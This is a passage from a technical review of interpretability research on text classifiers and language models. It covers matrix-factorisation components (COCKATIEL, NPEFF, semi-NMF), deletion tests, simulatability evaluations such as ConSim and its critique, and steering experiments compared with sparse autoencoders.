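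ConRAT's ten-word chunks are too short to score well on long passages. For taste, their precision is 45.3%, so about 4.5 of the ten words are correct. These words make up 13.1% of the annotated text, so the annotated passages must average about 34 words. Even a perfect ten-word chunk would recall only 29% of such a passage, for an F1 of about 45, which is below COCKATIEL's 50.9. Most of COCKATIEL's 22-point lead is therefore an artefact of the chunk length.

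The l = 20 comparison is fairer, though COCKATIEL still has no limit on how much text it can select. By the same arithmetic, its taste component covers about 69 words per review, more than a third of the average length of 184. Selecting this much text raises its recall (73.3%, against 33.9% for ConRAT) but lowers its precision (36.1%, against 56.5%). ConRAT is also more precise on average, although Jourdan and colleagues write that COCKATIEL has higher precision as well. The taste component still clearly tracks taste to some extent, since marking every word of every review as taste would give an F1 score of only about 31.

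The team used the annotations to choose the best-matching component for each aspect, and did so on the same reviews it used for the reported scores. The 47.0 is therefore the score when the right component is already known. Choosing components on half the reviews and scoring them on the other half would remove the overlap. The score might not fall much, since there are only 20 candidates and 994 reviews, but a user without annotations would still have to find the right component by reading.

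COCKATIEL explains a pre-trained transformer, while ConRAT is a recurrent network, so better components may simply reflect a better model. The reported accuracies, 95.2% and 91.4%, are not strictly comparable because the papers describe different cut-offs between positive and negative ratings.

Even if a component matched the annotations perfectly, that would not show that the classifier uses it. As Jourdan and colleagues acknowledge, the search for the best match ignored each component's importance to the prediction. The component that best matches "aroma" could have a Sobol index close to zero.

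### Deletion and insertion tests

The team tested the components' importance on IMDB, a collection of 50,000 film reviews, half of them positive. In the deletion test, it removed components one at a time, starting with the highest Sobol index, and recorded the class score. In the insertion test, it started with no components and added them in the same order. Insertion resembles steering, but starts from an empty layer instead of the model's ordinary activations. For comparison, the team repeated both tests in random and reverse order, using ten sets of 10,000 reviews.

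In both tests, the Sobol order changed the score faster than a random order and much faster than the reverse order. The components therefore affect the classifier's output, which neither Alammar nor *TASTY* had shown for their components.

Comparing deletion orders is a less demanding test than it looks. Suppose three components add 3, 2 and 1 to a score and nothing non-linear follows. Removing the largest first leaves 3, then 1, then 0. Removing the smallest first leaves 5, then 3, then 0, and a random order leaves 4, 2 and 0 on average. The Sobol order must lower the score fastest here because it ranks the components by the same contributions that the deletion test removes.

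The curves thus mainly confirm that the estimated ranking is accurate and holds across many reviews. They provide no evidence that NMF found better directions than another method would have. Fel and colleagues obtained a similar result on more than 100,000 images, where the Sobol order gave steeper curves than a gradient-based ranking. The advantage remained when they replaced NMF with other factorisations, including PCA and ICA. For COCKATIEL, a more informative control would be to remove random directions of the same size from the head and compare the drop in the score.

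The tests also leave out whatever NMF failed to reconstruct. They start from the product WH instead of the actual activations A, so the curves don't show any effect that the difference between the two has on the label. An analyst can check for this by counting how often WH and A give the same label. Subtracting a single component from A avoids the problem because it leaves the rest of A unchanged.

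### Activations that no text produces

Once the deletion test has removed every component, all the head's hidden neurons are at zero, and the scores depend only on the output layer's constants. Any review is unlikely to produce this state. The intermediate steps can be unnatural too. If reviewers who call a film the worst they have seen nearly always call it boring as well, then removing only the "boring" component creates a combination that the classifier has rarely processed. The Sobol calculation has the same weakness, because it varies each component independently.

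In a linear head, each component adds the same amount to the score regardless of the other components' values. But the result of changing one component alone does not predict how the classifier would treat a similar review without the boring parts, because changing the text would change other components too.

If an analyst removes a component from the feed-forward activations in block 3, the normalisation step rescales everything that remains, attention in later blocks may shift to other tokens, and some later neurons may start or stop firing. The label can change because the resulting activations are unusual for the network, even if it does not normally use the component. A large drop in the score is therefore weaker evidence that the network uses the component than it would be in the head.

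Several adjustments reduce this risk. COCKATIEL sets a removed component's weight to zero, but the general formula in its appendix allows other baselines. Using the component's average weight would keep the activations closer to normal. Removing random groups of neurons with the same total activation would show how much damage any removal of that size causes. The analyst can also delete the sentences where the component is strongest and rerun the classifier, so that the activations come from real text, even if the edited review reads oddly.

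Removing a component may also fail to remove the information it carries, because components often share neurons and another component may still contain part of the same signal. Jourdan addresses this in later work on gender bias, which predicts people's occupations from short biographies. It follows the same plan as COCKATIEL but uses singular value decomposition (SVD), whose dimensions are perpendicular, so that removing one dimension does not leave its content in another. Jourdan removed the dimensions most useful for predicting gender and then retrained the occupation classifier, which kept most of its accuracy.

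Perpendicular dimensions can still be statistically related, so the change of method does not guarantee that the information is gone. A more direct check is to train a new classifier to predict gender from the edited vectors. The same check would work for an NMF component. If a new classifier can still recover the supposed concept after the component is removed, the deletion test underestimated how much the model relies on that concept.

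### Whether later explanations can be faithful

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, argue that methods such as COCKATIEL cannot guarantee that a model uses the concepts they find, because the model never encountered those concepts during training. Their alternative, ECO-Concept, learns its concepts together with the task. It scores how strongly a text expresses each of 20 concepts and computes the label from these scores with a single linear layer.

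As the objection says, NMF ignores the label, so it can't guarantee that the classifier uses the components it finds. But a classifier can learn to use a pattern that nobody named or labelled, so training exposure is not the right test of use. The intervention experiments test for use directly. If removing a component changes the score, the head was relying on activations in that component, regardless of when the analyst discovered it.

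The intervention tests provide weaker evidence for the names given to components. They show that the head uses a direction labelled "boring film", but that direction may also respond to long films or to a particular kind of reviewer. Sun and colleagues ran COCKATIEL with 20 components on seven datasets. Only 35% of its components for IMDB had a clear meaning, and the highest share on any dataset was 65%. ECO-Concept's shares ranged from 60% to 85%. A language model summarised the examples for each component, so these figures partly depend on its summaries.

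People did better with COCKATIEL's components than those percentages suggest. Shown four examples, one from a different component, they picked out the intruder 83% of the time on IMDB and at least 63% on every dataset. Guessing would give 25%. ECO-Concept scored higher on all seven datasets, with 90% on IMDB. A component can evidently group similar texts even when it is hard to summarise in words. None of these measures tests faithfulness, and Jourdan and colleagues left simulatability to future work.

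ECO-Concept also explains a newly trained model rather than an existing classifier. Its accuracy equals or slightly exceeds that of an ordinary RoBERTa classifier on the datasets tested, so it is a reasonable choice for a new system. But training a replacement cannot show why an existing classifier rejected an application last month. ECO-Concept's last step is easy to follow, but its concepts still come from a RoBERTa encoder whose internal computation remains unexplained.

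### Factorising the effect of parameters

*NPEFF* takes the model's output into account from the start, because it factorises Fisher matrices instead of activations. If δ is a small change to all the parameters θ, then

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\theta+\delta}\big) \approx \tfrac12\, \delta^{\top} F(x)\, \delta, \qquad F(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\nabla \log p(y|x)\, \nabla \log p(y|x)^{\top}\big]$$

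The KL divergence on the left measures how far the predicted probabilities move. F(x) is the Fisher matrix for text x, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters, and the average over labels y is weighted by the model's own probabilities.

With two labels, the matrix takes a simple form:

$$F(x) = p(1-p)\, \nabla z\, \nabla z^{\top}$$

where z is the difference between the two label scores and p is the probability of one label. The factor p(1−p) is 0.25 for a text at 50% and about 0.01 for one at 99%, so an undecided text can count about 25 times as much. Michael Matena and Colin Raffel, who developed the method, found that outlying texts dominated their first components, and they therefore rescaled every matrix to the same size.

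The simpler version of the method keeps only the diagonal of F(x), which has one non-negative number per parameter. Stacking these diagonals gives a table with a row for each text and a column for each parameter, and factorising it is ordinary NMF. BERT-base would need 110 million columns, so the method keeps only the largest entries for each text. The other version represents each component by a vector g_k, and predicts that a parameter change δ will affect a text in proportion to

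$$\sum_{k} W_{tk}\,(g_k \cdot \delta)^2$$

Here W_tk is the weight of component k on text t. Changing the parameters along g_k should therefore disturb the predictions for texts with a high W_tk and have little effect on the rest.

Because the columns are parameters, a component can include feed-forward weights from any block, along with attention weights. Unlike a component of ordinary activations, it cannot consist purely of activity irrelevant to the label. However, the gradients take a lot of compute, and the method gives no token curves because the rows are whole texts.

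Matena and Raffel applied the second version to two fine-tuned BERT-base classifiers. One classified whether two questions were duplicates. One of its components covered question pairs that differ only in a place name, such as questions about the best eye hospital in Kolkata and in Pune, which the model correctly classified as non-duplicates. The other classified whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One of its components covered pairs where the second sentence adds a detail, such as "eating fruit" instead of "eating". Both components correspond to ways of solving the task, whereas earlier interpretations of feed-forward components mostly found punctuation and syntax.

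To test each component, the researchers shifted the parameters a small distance along g_k, after removing most of its overlap with other components. They then compared how much predictions changed on the component's top 128 texts and on 10,000 random texts, using only texts held out of the factorisation. For the median component of the sentence classifier, predictions changed 7.64 times as much on the top texts as on the random ones. The ratio for the diagonal version was 5.26, but that version used a different procedure for choosing the parameter change, which may explain the difference.

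The top texts might be more sensitive to any change. Matena and Raffel checked this by comparing the sizes of the Fisher matrices, which generally differed much less than the effects did. They also tried each shift in both directions and kept the stronger result, which can only raise the ratios. Even so, the effects are selective, and they appear in texts that were not used to find the components.

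The test confirms a link between a set of parameters and a set of texts. The name is still an interpretation of what the texts have in common. A later version of the paper acknowledges that such experiments "fall short of proving that the model implements particular algorithms".

To test a case where the algorithm is known, the researchers used a transformer compiled from a short program for a toy version of the sentence task. In a factorisation with 32 components, 30 had top texts that all shared a concept from the program, compared with 92 of 128 in a larger factorisation. This is encouraging, but a compiled program may be much tidier than anything a network learns from data.

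They also compared the sentence classifier's components with clusters of its final marker vectors. The two groupings had little in common, with an average best-match similarity of about 0.2 on a scale where identical groupings score 1. Yet a standard gradient-based test found that every cluster and every component had a statistically significant link to at least one label. Such links are therefore easy to find, and one would be weak support for a feed-forward component too.

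Finally, Matena and Raffel used the method to look for faulty reasoning. They learned 64 extra components from texts that the sentence classifier got wrong, and selected 48 components for which it had misclassified at least half of the top texts. For four of the 48, disrupting the parameters behind the component raised overall accuracy by at least 0.5%. The researchers call this mostly a proof of concept. Some of these gains could be due to luck, and since the classifier was trained on one dataset and tested on another, they may partly reflect a better fit to the new dataset.

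## Tests of whether components help predict the classifier

If a component explains a classifier's decisions, seeing it should help people predict those decisions more accurately. Researchers call this property simulatability. Removing a component shows whether the classifier uses it, but not whether a reader learns anything from it, which a prediction test measures.

An explanation of a classifier can improve a reader's predictions only on texts where the classifier does something the reader would not expect. Suppose a film-review classifier has learned to mark sequels as negative, and one of its components is strongest on "sequel" and "franchise". Most people would guess that the classifier labels a favourable review of a sequel "positive". A reader who knew about the component and its link to the negative label could correctly guess "negative". Knowing this would not help with a favourable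 review of any other film, because the obvious guess is already right.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, set four rules for such tests. Participants predict the classifier's labels for new texts, because an explanation can reveal the label of its own text. Researchers compare each score with a baseline score on the same examples without explanations. They balance texts that the classifier got right with texts it got wrong, so that participants can't succeed by working out the true label. Participants also have to answer every question, so that a high score can't come from a few easy cases.

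Under these rules, explanations of text classifiers helped very little. Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation, none based on NMF, on 32 students. On film reviews, the students predicted 62.7% of the labels correctly before seeing explanations. The best method raised this by 3.8 points, with a margin of error of about 11, and one method lowered it by 1.9 points. None of the five changes was statistically significant. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much they helped.

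Even a clear gain in a reader's predictions would not show that the classifier uses a component. In a classifier that reads only the marker token, a final-block component on other tokens cannot affect the label, but it may still be active mostly in negative reviews, and knowing this would help the reader predict the label. Conversely, a component that the classifier relies on heavily will not help the reader if the words chosen to describe it are misleading.

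### How ConSim tests components

In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) used language models in place of human readers, which let them compare several factorisation methods across more than 20,000 settings. They knew of no earlier work that had applied simulatability to explanations of this kind.

The team used four datasets: IMDB film reviews, Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, short biographies labelled with one of ten occupations, and tweets labelled with one of four emotions. It fine-tuned DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and T5 (a model that takes text as input and generates new text) on each dataset. It also used Llama-3-8B without fine-tuning, giving it the task in a prompt.

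NMF could not run on any of these three models because their activations include negative numbers. The team therefore made second versions of DistilBERT and T5, adding a ReLU just before the layer it wanted to factorise, and then fine-tuned them. These classifiers learned to work without negative values, so NMF discards nothing. But the results apply to altered classifiers, and an ordinary DistilBERT may organise its activations differently.

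The factorisation used the penultimate layer, which in DistilBERT gives the final vector of the marker token. The table therefore has one row per text or text fragment, and its columns are not feed-forward neurons. All classes share a single factorisation.

The team described each component by the five words that activated it most. Labels written by a language model worked less well. To link components to classes, the team multiplied each component's weight by the gradient of the label score with respect to that weight. If only a linear step remains before the label, this product is the component's exact contribution to the score. The prompts showed the links as plus and minus signs and left out components with less than 5% of the total importance for every class.

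GPT-4o-mini then had to predict the classifier's labels. The simplest prompt contained only the task description and the list of classes. Other prompts added the components, 20 example texts with the classifier's labels, or both, and the fullest prompt also showed which components had contributed to each example. The score is the share of 20 new texts on which the guess ŷ matches the classifier's label f(x):

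$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} \mathbf{1}\{\hat y_i = f(x_i)\}$$

The formula does not use the true labels. Each set of 40 texts was split between examples and test, and the classifier had mislabelled half of the 40.

A language model can sort biographies by occupation without any help, so the team also ran every prompt with anonymised class names, such as "Class_0" for "Surgeon". GPT-4o-mini then had to work out what each class meant from the examples or the components.

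Scores from different datasets are not comparable, since guessing among ten occupations is harder than guessing between two labels. The team compared methods in pairs, using only matched settings, and counted how often each one scored higher. They then ranked each method by how many others it beat or tied, a system borrowed from voting theory. The ranking ignores how large the differences in score were.

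### The ranking and the size of the gains

NMF came first. SAEs and ICA tied for second, followed by the layer's individual dimensions without factorisation. Prompts that gave GPT-4o-mini no explanation came fifth, slightly ahead of prompts that showed it components from PCA or SVD.

| NMF compared with | Share of settings NMF won | Average lead in points | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual dimensions | 53% | 1.0 | 8.3 |
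| SAE | 58% | 2.6 | 8.4 |
| ICA | 60% | 4.2 | 11.2 |
| No explanation | 65% | 7.6 | 14.6 |
| PCA | 66% | 8.8 | 15.4 |
| SVD | 68% | 9.9 | 16.4 |

Each text in a test of 20 is worth 5 points, so GPT-4o-mini correctly predicted the classifier's output on about one and a half more texts per test with NMF components than with no explanation, and about half a text more than with SAEs. Poché and colleagues warn that they probably underestimated SAEs because they did not use the latest versions.

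NMF's lead over individual dimensions is the smallest in the table, and it is the most relevant to whether grouping neurons is worthwhile. On the altered DistilBERT, individual dimensions ranked first, with NMF and ICA tied for second. Training with a ReLU may have made single dimensions easier to interpret, which would leave less for NMF to add. NMF was tested only on the two altered models, whereas the other methods were also tested on the three unaltered ones, so its overall rank is based on fewer models.

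The average gain also hides a large difference between prompts. For the three best methods together, adding the components changed the score by these amounts:

| Class names | Without example texts | With example texts |
|---|---|---|
| Real | +1.7 points | −0.3 points |
| Anonymised | +15.0 points | +5.8 points |

With real class names, the components made almost no difference, and the team suspected that GPT-4o-mini was solving the task directly without using them. Nearly all the benefit came from the anonymised prompts. Showing which components had contributed to each example did not raise the scores further.

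NMF also scored highest with two more advanced models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, on a subset of the settings. It scored 14.3 points higher than providing no explanation with Flash and 15.7 points higher with Pro, but only 1.3 and 3.3 points higher than individual dimensions. This subset had no two-label datasets, and half its prompts had anonymised classes.

A high score doesn't directly measure faithfulness either. Across methods, scores rose somewhat with measures of how well the components preserved the classifier's output (rank correlations of up to 0.46). They had a stronger, negative correlation with the share of components active on a typical text (−0.62). Part of NMF's success may come from its explanations being short and easy to read.

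As evidence that language models can stand in for people, the ConSim team cites *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024), which repeated a user study with seven language models. The best model reproduced six of the study's nine statistical outcomes. Agreement was perfect on predicting a system's output, the part closest to ConSim. But the original participants used a few listed facts to judge whether drivers were over the alcohol limit and whether chemicals were safe. Reading components of a text classifier is a rather different task, and the ConSim team acknowledges that human readers might produce a different ranking.

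### The shortcut through the task itself

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (September 2026) argued that language models can score well on these tests without using the explanations. They repeated ConSim with six datasets and ten times as many samples of texts. Qwen-3.5-9B was the main simulator (the model that predicts the classifier's labels), and they added three others for the central comparisons. The classifiers were publicly available models with negative activations, so they used semi-NMF instead of NMF.

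With real class names, explanations again made little difference. The team compared three kinds of explanation, which were components from an SAE, importance scores for single words, and written justifications. The SAE components typically added one to three points for three of the four simulators. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with every kind of explanation than with none.

The gains may be so small because the explanations contain little useful information, or because the simulators do not use the information they get. The team thinks the second is more likely, for several reasons.

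Simulators given no examples or explanations scored above 70% on several datasets. The classifier mislabelled half the texts, so a simulator that always gave the official label would score 50%. To score 70%, a simulator must match at least 40% of the classifier's errors, and these simulators did so without any information about the classifier. This can happen if the texts are ambiguous or their official labels are wrong.

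On IMDB, by contrast, the simulators mostly gave the true label and failed to predict the classifier's errors. When the prompt contained only the class names, every simulator agreed with the true label more than 90% of the time. They agreed with the classifier 45% to 53% of the time, whatever the prompt contained.

The quality of the components also seemed to matter little. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, the main SVD component for "dentist" had the words "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty" and counted against the class, while the main SAE component had "Dentistry" and "teeth" and counted in its favour. Yet both methods averaged 71.2%. Explicitly telling the simulator to imitate another classifier, even where it disagreed, generally lowered the scores.

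The clearest gains came on GoEmotions, a dataset of online comments with easily confused labels such as anger and annoyance. A simulator can't easily solve that task alone, so the components can help more. This fits the shortcut explanation but also shows that simulators sometimes use the explanations they read. Poché and colleagues accept that their results do not prove that the explanations go unused.

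Poor explanations could account for some of the same results. On IMDB, a simulator needs information about when the classifier will make a mistake. A component described by "boring" and "dull" and linked to the negative label doesn't provide this, because any reader already expects those words to signal a bad review. Even a simulator that made full use of such a component would make the same predictions without it.

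### Anonymised classes and the answer key

Poché and colleagues found that anonymising the classes, which was meant to remove the original shortcut, created another. They invented a deliberately uninformative explanation called classes-as-concepts, in which each component is the name of a class. With real class names, this explanation matches "surgeon" with "surgeon", and scores differed by only 0.2 points from those with no explanation. With anonymised classes, the simulator can learn from it that Class_0 means "surgeon" and again sort biographies by itself.

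In the anonymised tests, this explanation scored 13.8 points higher than no explanation and 2.2 points higher than the SAE, the best of the real methods. The SAE's gain was therefore about 11.6 points, less than a simulator gets from the class names alone. A simulator can gain this much without knowing how the classifier reaches its decisions. Anonymising the words in the explanation as well would not fully prevent this, because synonyms and related words can still reveal the class.

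ConSim's NMF components can leak the classes in the same way. Its appendix prints an example prompt for the altered T5 on the biographies, with 20 NMF components. One component linked to attorneys has the top words "attorneys", "attorney", "lawyers", "lawyer" and "counsel". For all of the ten occupations except "physician", the class name is among the top five words of a component linked to it, so the list would help identify the classes even if their names were anonymised.

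Another component in the same prompt is more informative about the classifier than the attorney component. Its top words are "patel", "bangalore", "delhi", "nagar" and "india", and it counts towards "dentist", a connection few readers would expect. If the connection is real, the classifier should sometimes mistake Indian doctors in other fields for dentists, and changing the place names in a biography should sometimes change the label. An average over 20 texts does not give such components extra weight for being more informative.

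### How much of NMF's ranking survives

The order stayed broadly the same when the 2026 team reused ConSim's original prompts, with both real and anonymised classes. SAEs came first, followed by ICA and semi-NMF. All three scored higher than no explanation, while PCA and SVD stayed near the bottom. With revised prompts and all six datasets, semi-NMF rose to second.

On prompts with real class names, most of the ranking of methods disappeared. SAEs still beat each of the five other methods by 1.3 to 1.8 points, and these differences were statistically significant. The only other significant difference was between ICA and SVD. Semi-NMF did not differ significantly from PCA, SVD or individual dimensions. The advantage of NMF-like components over PCA and SVD therefore depends largely on anonymised prompts, where revealing the classes is enough to score well.

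The 2026 study did not run ordinary NMF, so NMF's first place in ConSim remains untested. Semi-NMF placed lower in the 2026 study, but this does not refute ConSim's result, because the later study's classifiers also had no added ReLU. Running classes-as-concepts, which is a plain list of class names, on ConSim's altered DistilBERT and T5 would show whether NMF can beat it.

Antonin Poché led both ConSim and the 2026 paper that criticises it, and Fanny Jourdan, ConSim's last author, is the second author of the critique. The 2026 paper is therefore the closest thing to a reply from the ConSim team. Their ConSim co-authors do not seem to have replied separately. Poché and Jourdan's team would keep automated tests, but recommends including more of the classifier's errors, using several simulators and unfamiliar or difficult tasks, and always comparing the results with those from an explanation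 that only leaks the classes. The team's own simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason step by step. Stronger models might make better use of explanations, but they would also be better at solving the task directly.

### Tests with human readers

No one appears to have tested whether NMF components of feed-forward activations help people predict a text classifier's output. The most similar studies use a different kind of explanation, use different data or address a different question.

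Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, studied the type of classifier closest to those in this report. They fine-tuned BERT to detect fake hotel reviews and recruited 173 crowdworkers for a study of this classifier and a simpler one. The task suits a prediction test because people are barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews and have few expectations of their own. Participants correctly predicted 57.1% of BERT's labels without explanations and between 55.7% and 60.5% with four kinds of explanation. None of the differences was significant.

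The participants also edited reviews to make BERT change its label, and here one explanation helped. Participants who had trained with highlighted words and a list of the 20 words most typical of each class changed the label of 31.6% of reviews in later tests without these aids, compared with 12.4% for participants who had seen no explanation. ConSim also presents NMF components as words linked to classes, so an editing test might reveal benefits that a prediction test misses. But the useful words came from a simple linear model trained to imitate BERT, not from BERT's activations, so people can learn to manipulate a classifier without learning how it works inside.

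The evidence from human studies of NMF itself comes mainly from images. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (2020) compared NMF with clustering and PCA on image classifiers. Participants saw an image with one component highlighted and chose the matching explanation from five candidates. They also named components in their own words, and the researchers measured how well the names agreed. These tasks test whether people recognise a component, which they could do without being able to predict any of the classifier's labels.

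For text, Jourdan and colleagues compared COCKATIEL with annotated beer reviews but did not ask anyone to predict the classifier's output. They named the components themselves and expect that other readers would choose different names. Sun and colleagues did ask people to predict a model's outputs from concept explanations. They report that hard-to-understand explanations reduced trust, but this does not show whether people's predictions got better or worse. Their wider comparison includes COCKATIEL, but its components come from the classification head.

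A direct test on feed-forward components could combine the best features of these studies. One group of readers would see the components, another only the class names, and a third no explanation. All three groups would then predict the classifier's labels for texts it often gets wrong, and edit some of those texts to change the label it assigns.

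## Steering experiments in generative language models

A steering experiment tests a component's name without a human reader. The analyst adds the component to the activations while the model runs and checks whether the output changes as the name predicts. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) ran the main study of this kind on factorised feed-forward activations, in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*. The paper appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026 as *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, the title used in earlier sections. The study used GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, which are generative models rather than fine-tuned classifiers.

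### From a neuron group to a change in the text

The team factorised one layer at a time with semi-NMF, keeping only the largest 1% of neuron weights in each component. A feed-forward layer in Llama 3.1 has 14,336 neurons, so each component contains about 143.

Steering with component k means adding some multiple α of its neuron weights to a token's activations a. The layer's output matrix V then turns the addition into the same multiple of the component's output vector:

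$$(a + \alpha H_k)\,V = aV + \alpha\, o_k$$

A generative model gives every token w in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, by multiplying its final vector with a vector u_w that belongs to w. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. If no further layers followed, and leaving out normalisation, steering would change the logit of w by

$$\Delta z_w = \alpha\,(o_k \cdot u_w)$$

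Suppose a group has two neurons with weights 2 and 1 and output vectors (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, −1). The group's output vector is their weighted sum, (2, 1, 3). If the vector for "Monday" is (1, 0, 1) and the vector for "cat" is (0, 2, −1), steering with α = 1 raises the logit of "Monday" by 5 and lowers that of "cat" by 1. If the group is in an earlier layer, later blocks also respond to the added vector, so the formula no longer holds.

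### Testing the names on new sentences

Before steering, Shafran and colleagues tested whether the components responded to what their names said. GPT-4o-mini looked at the tokens with the highest token weights for a component and described what they had in common. A language model then wrote five new sentences that fitted the description and five on unrelated topics. The team ran all ten through the model and compared the activations a_t on every token t with the component:

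$$S = \log \frac{\bar a_{\text{activating}}}{\bar a_{\text{neutral}}}, \qquad \bar a = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5} \max_{t \in s}\, \cos(H_k, a_t)$$

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. Only the best-matching token in each sentence affects the score. A positive score means the component matched the fitting sentences better than the unrelated ones.

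Over 75% of the components had positive scores in every model and layer tested. Results were similar with 100, 200, 300 and 400 components. This improves on the readings of single texts, because a name that fits only the original tokens should fail on new sentences. But zero is a low threshold, since a component unrelated to its description would still score above it about half the time.

The average scores show more. These are for Llama 3.1, with two settings for the share of neuron weights kept:

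| Layer | 1% of weights kept | 10% of weights kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.99 | 2.51 |
| 6 | 1.67 | 1.78 |
| 12 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| 18 | 2.35 | 1.86 |
| 25 | 1.89 | 1.98 |
| 31 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

If the logarithm is natural, a score of 2.99 means the fitting sentences matched about 20 times as well as the unrelated ones, and 0.48 means about 1.6 times. The paper calls 1% the best setting for detection, but 10% scored higher in four of these six layers. The differences are small compared with the spread between components, so the choice of setting makes little difference here.

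Because the score is a ratio, it depends more on how exclusive a component's response is than on how strong it is. A component with similarities of 0.20 and 0.01 scores 3.0, while one with 0.60 and 0.30 scores 0.7. This may help explain the high scores in layer 0. The team suggests that activations there mix fewer concepts because they have passed through little attention. Another reason could be that many layer-0 components respond to single words. The paper's example from that layer is a component for "resonate" and its variants. The instructions for the unrelated sentences ruled out any word related to the description, so such a component would have almost nothing to match in them.

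Components in later layers can respond to more varied wording. One in layer 23, which the team labelled "historical documentation", responded to "stone carvings", "historical narratives" and "forgotten texts", phrases that a word detector could not group.

### The steering test

The team steered the model by giving it the opening "I think that" and adding one component while it continued the text. Because output vectors differ in length, the same strength α could have a small effect for one component and a very large effect for another. The team therefore chose the strengths for each component to match seven target values of the KL divergence between the normal and steered next-token probabilities. At each strength, it sampled eight continuations with the component added and eight with it subtracted, for a total of 7 × 2 × 8 = 112 completions per component.

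GPT-4o-mini graded each completion from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the described concept (c) and again for fluency (f). The combined score is the harmonic mean:

$$\frac{2cf}{c+f}$$

A text that expresses the concept partially and reads perfectly (c = 1, f = 2) gets 1.33. Fluent text that ignores the concept gets 0, and so does gibberish about the concept. For each component, the team kept the best result among the 14 combinations of strength and sign. The average combined scores for Llama 3.1 were:

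| Layer | 1% of weights kept | 5% of weights kept | 10% of weights kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 23 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| 31 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

Here the smallest groups scored highest in every layer. Scores were still low, given a maximum of 2, even though each component had 14 chances to do well. The standard deviation in layer 23 is 0.32, so some components steered the text clearly and others hardly at all. In layer 0, steering often brought out the concept but ruined the text's fluency, since every later layer processes the altered vectors.

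Trying both signs avoids missing an effect by pushing in only one direction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of SAE features, describes steering code that at first always pushed in the positive direction. On a test model where the matching feature pointed the other way, the push drove values below zero, ReLU clipped them, and the measured effect was exactly 0.0. Interpreting the sign is harder with Semi-NMF because its token weights are never negative, so the factorisation only ever adds components. If subtracting a component makes the model write about weekdays, the component presumably makes weekdays less likely in normal use. The Semi-NMF paper allows for components that suppress a concept, but a good score alone isn't enough to tell whether a component promotes or suppresses its concept.

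The descriptions cause a bigger problem. For early layers, GPT-4o-mini wrote them from the texts that activate a component, as in the detection test. For later layers, the team multiplied the output vector by the vocabulary vectors and had the description written from the tokens with the highest and lowest results. Grading the steered text against such a description is close to circular. If a vector makes "Monday" and "Friday" more likely, its description will be about weekdays, and it will then score well for making the model write about weekdays. The test does check that the vector's effect survives the remaining layers and leaves the text readable, but it can't show that the component responds to weekdays in the input. A late component could even pass the detection test with one description and the steering test with a different one.

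GPT-4o-mini also wrote the 200 sentences used for the factorisation, so one model supplied the data, the descriptions and the grades.

### Sparse autoencoders and labelled examples as competitors

The team compared semi-NMF with three alternatives. The first used 100 random features per layer from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, two public collections of SAEs. The SAEs had learned these features from the outputs of feed-forward layers. For the second, the team trained its own SAEs with 100 features on the same activations that semi-NMF had factorised. The third, difference-in-means, needs labelled examples. For each concept, the team generated 72 sentences that express it and 72 that do not, then subtracted the average vector of the second set from that of the first.

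In the steering test, semi-NMF beat both kinds of SAE in every layer. According to the abstract, it also outperforms difference-in-means, a supervised method, but the results section has only the weaker claim that it "often matches or exceeds" that method. These comparisons appear in a chart, with no table of the competitors' scores. In the detection test, semi-NMF did about as well as the public SAEs or better, and better than the SAEs trained on the same data.

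Shafran and colleagues attribute their method's lead over difference-in-means to noise. If most of the 72 sentences about weekdays also mention work, the difference between the averages points partly towards work. The effect should be worst in early layers, where the vectors still depend mainly on individual words. This is plausible, but the baseline's supervision was unusual in that its concepts were descriptions GPT-4o-mini had written for components and SAE features. A vague description produces unfocused sentences, which would make difference-in-means perform worse.

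The SAEs that the team trained itself were weak baselines, because two hundred sentences contain only a few thousand tokens, which is very little for training an SAE. The team trained 252 SAEs and compared 2,520 checkpoints, but the features tended either to fire on too many tokens or never to fire at all. The team expects that small SAEs could do better with more tuning. The comparison does support the practical point that semi-NMF is easier to get working on a small collection of texts.

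How well the public SAEs steer a model depends heavily on which features are chosen. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, responded to AxBench, a steering benchmark on which SAEs had done worse than simple baselines. They matched features from SAEs for Gemma 2 to user-assigned tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. For example, a feature that fires on most posts tagged "baseball" and few others is labelled "baseball". They then dropped features that scored poorly on a separate measure of suitability for steering, and kept the 50 best matches. With these features, SAEs came close to LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights to steer the model, but asking the model to write about the topic still worked better.

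A random sample of 100 features, many with poor labels, could therefore make an SAE look worse at steering than it is. But the rebuttal doesn't reverse the semi-NMF result, because Jørgensen and Hansen used labelled posts and selected for steering ability, whereas the semi-NMF scores are averages over all 100 components. Applying their selection to both methods would be a fairer comparison, but nobody seems to have done this.

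### Neurons for the days of the week

The study's most detailed experiment concerns weekdays. The team had a language model write 200 sentences about days, months and other units of time, and factorised GPT-2's activations on them. Some components matched single days. The team then repeatedly factorised the neuron weights, using fewer components each time, which merged the day components into broader ones. One of these responded to "Saturday", "Sunday" and "weekend", and another to days in general.

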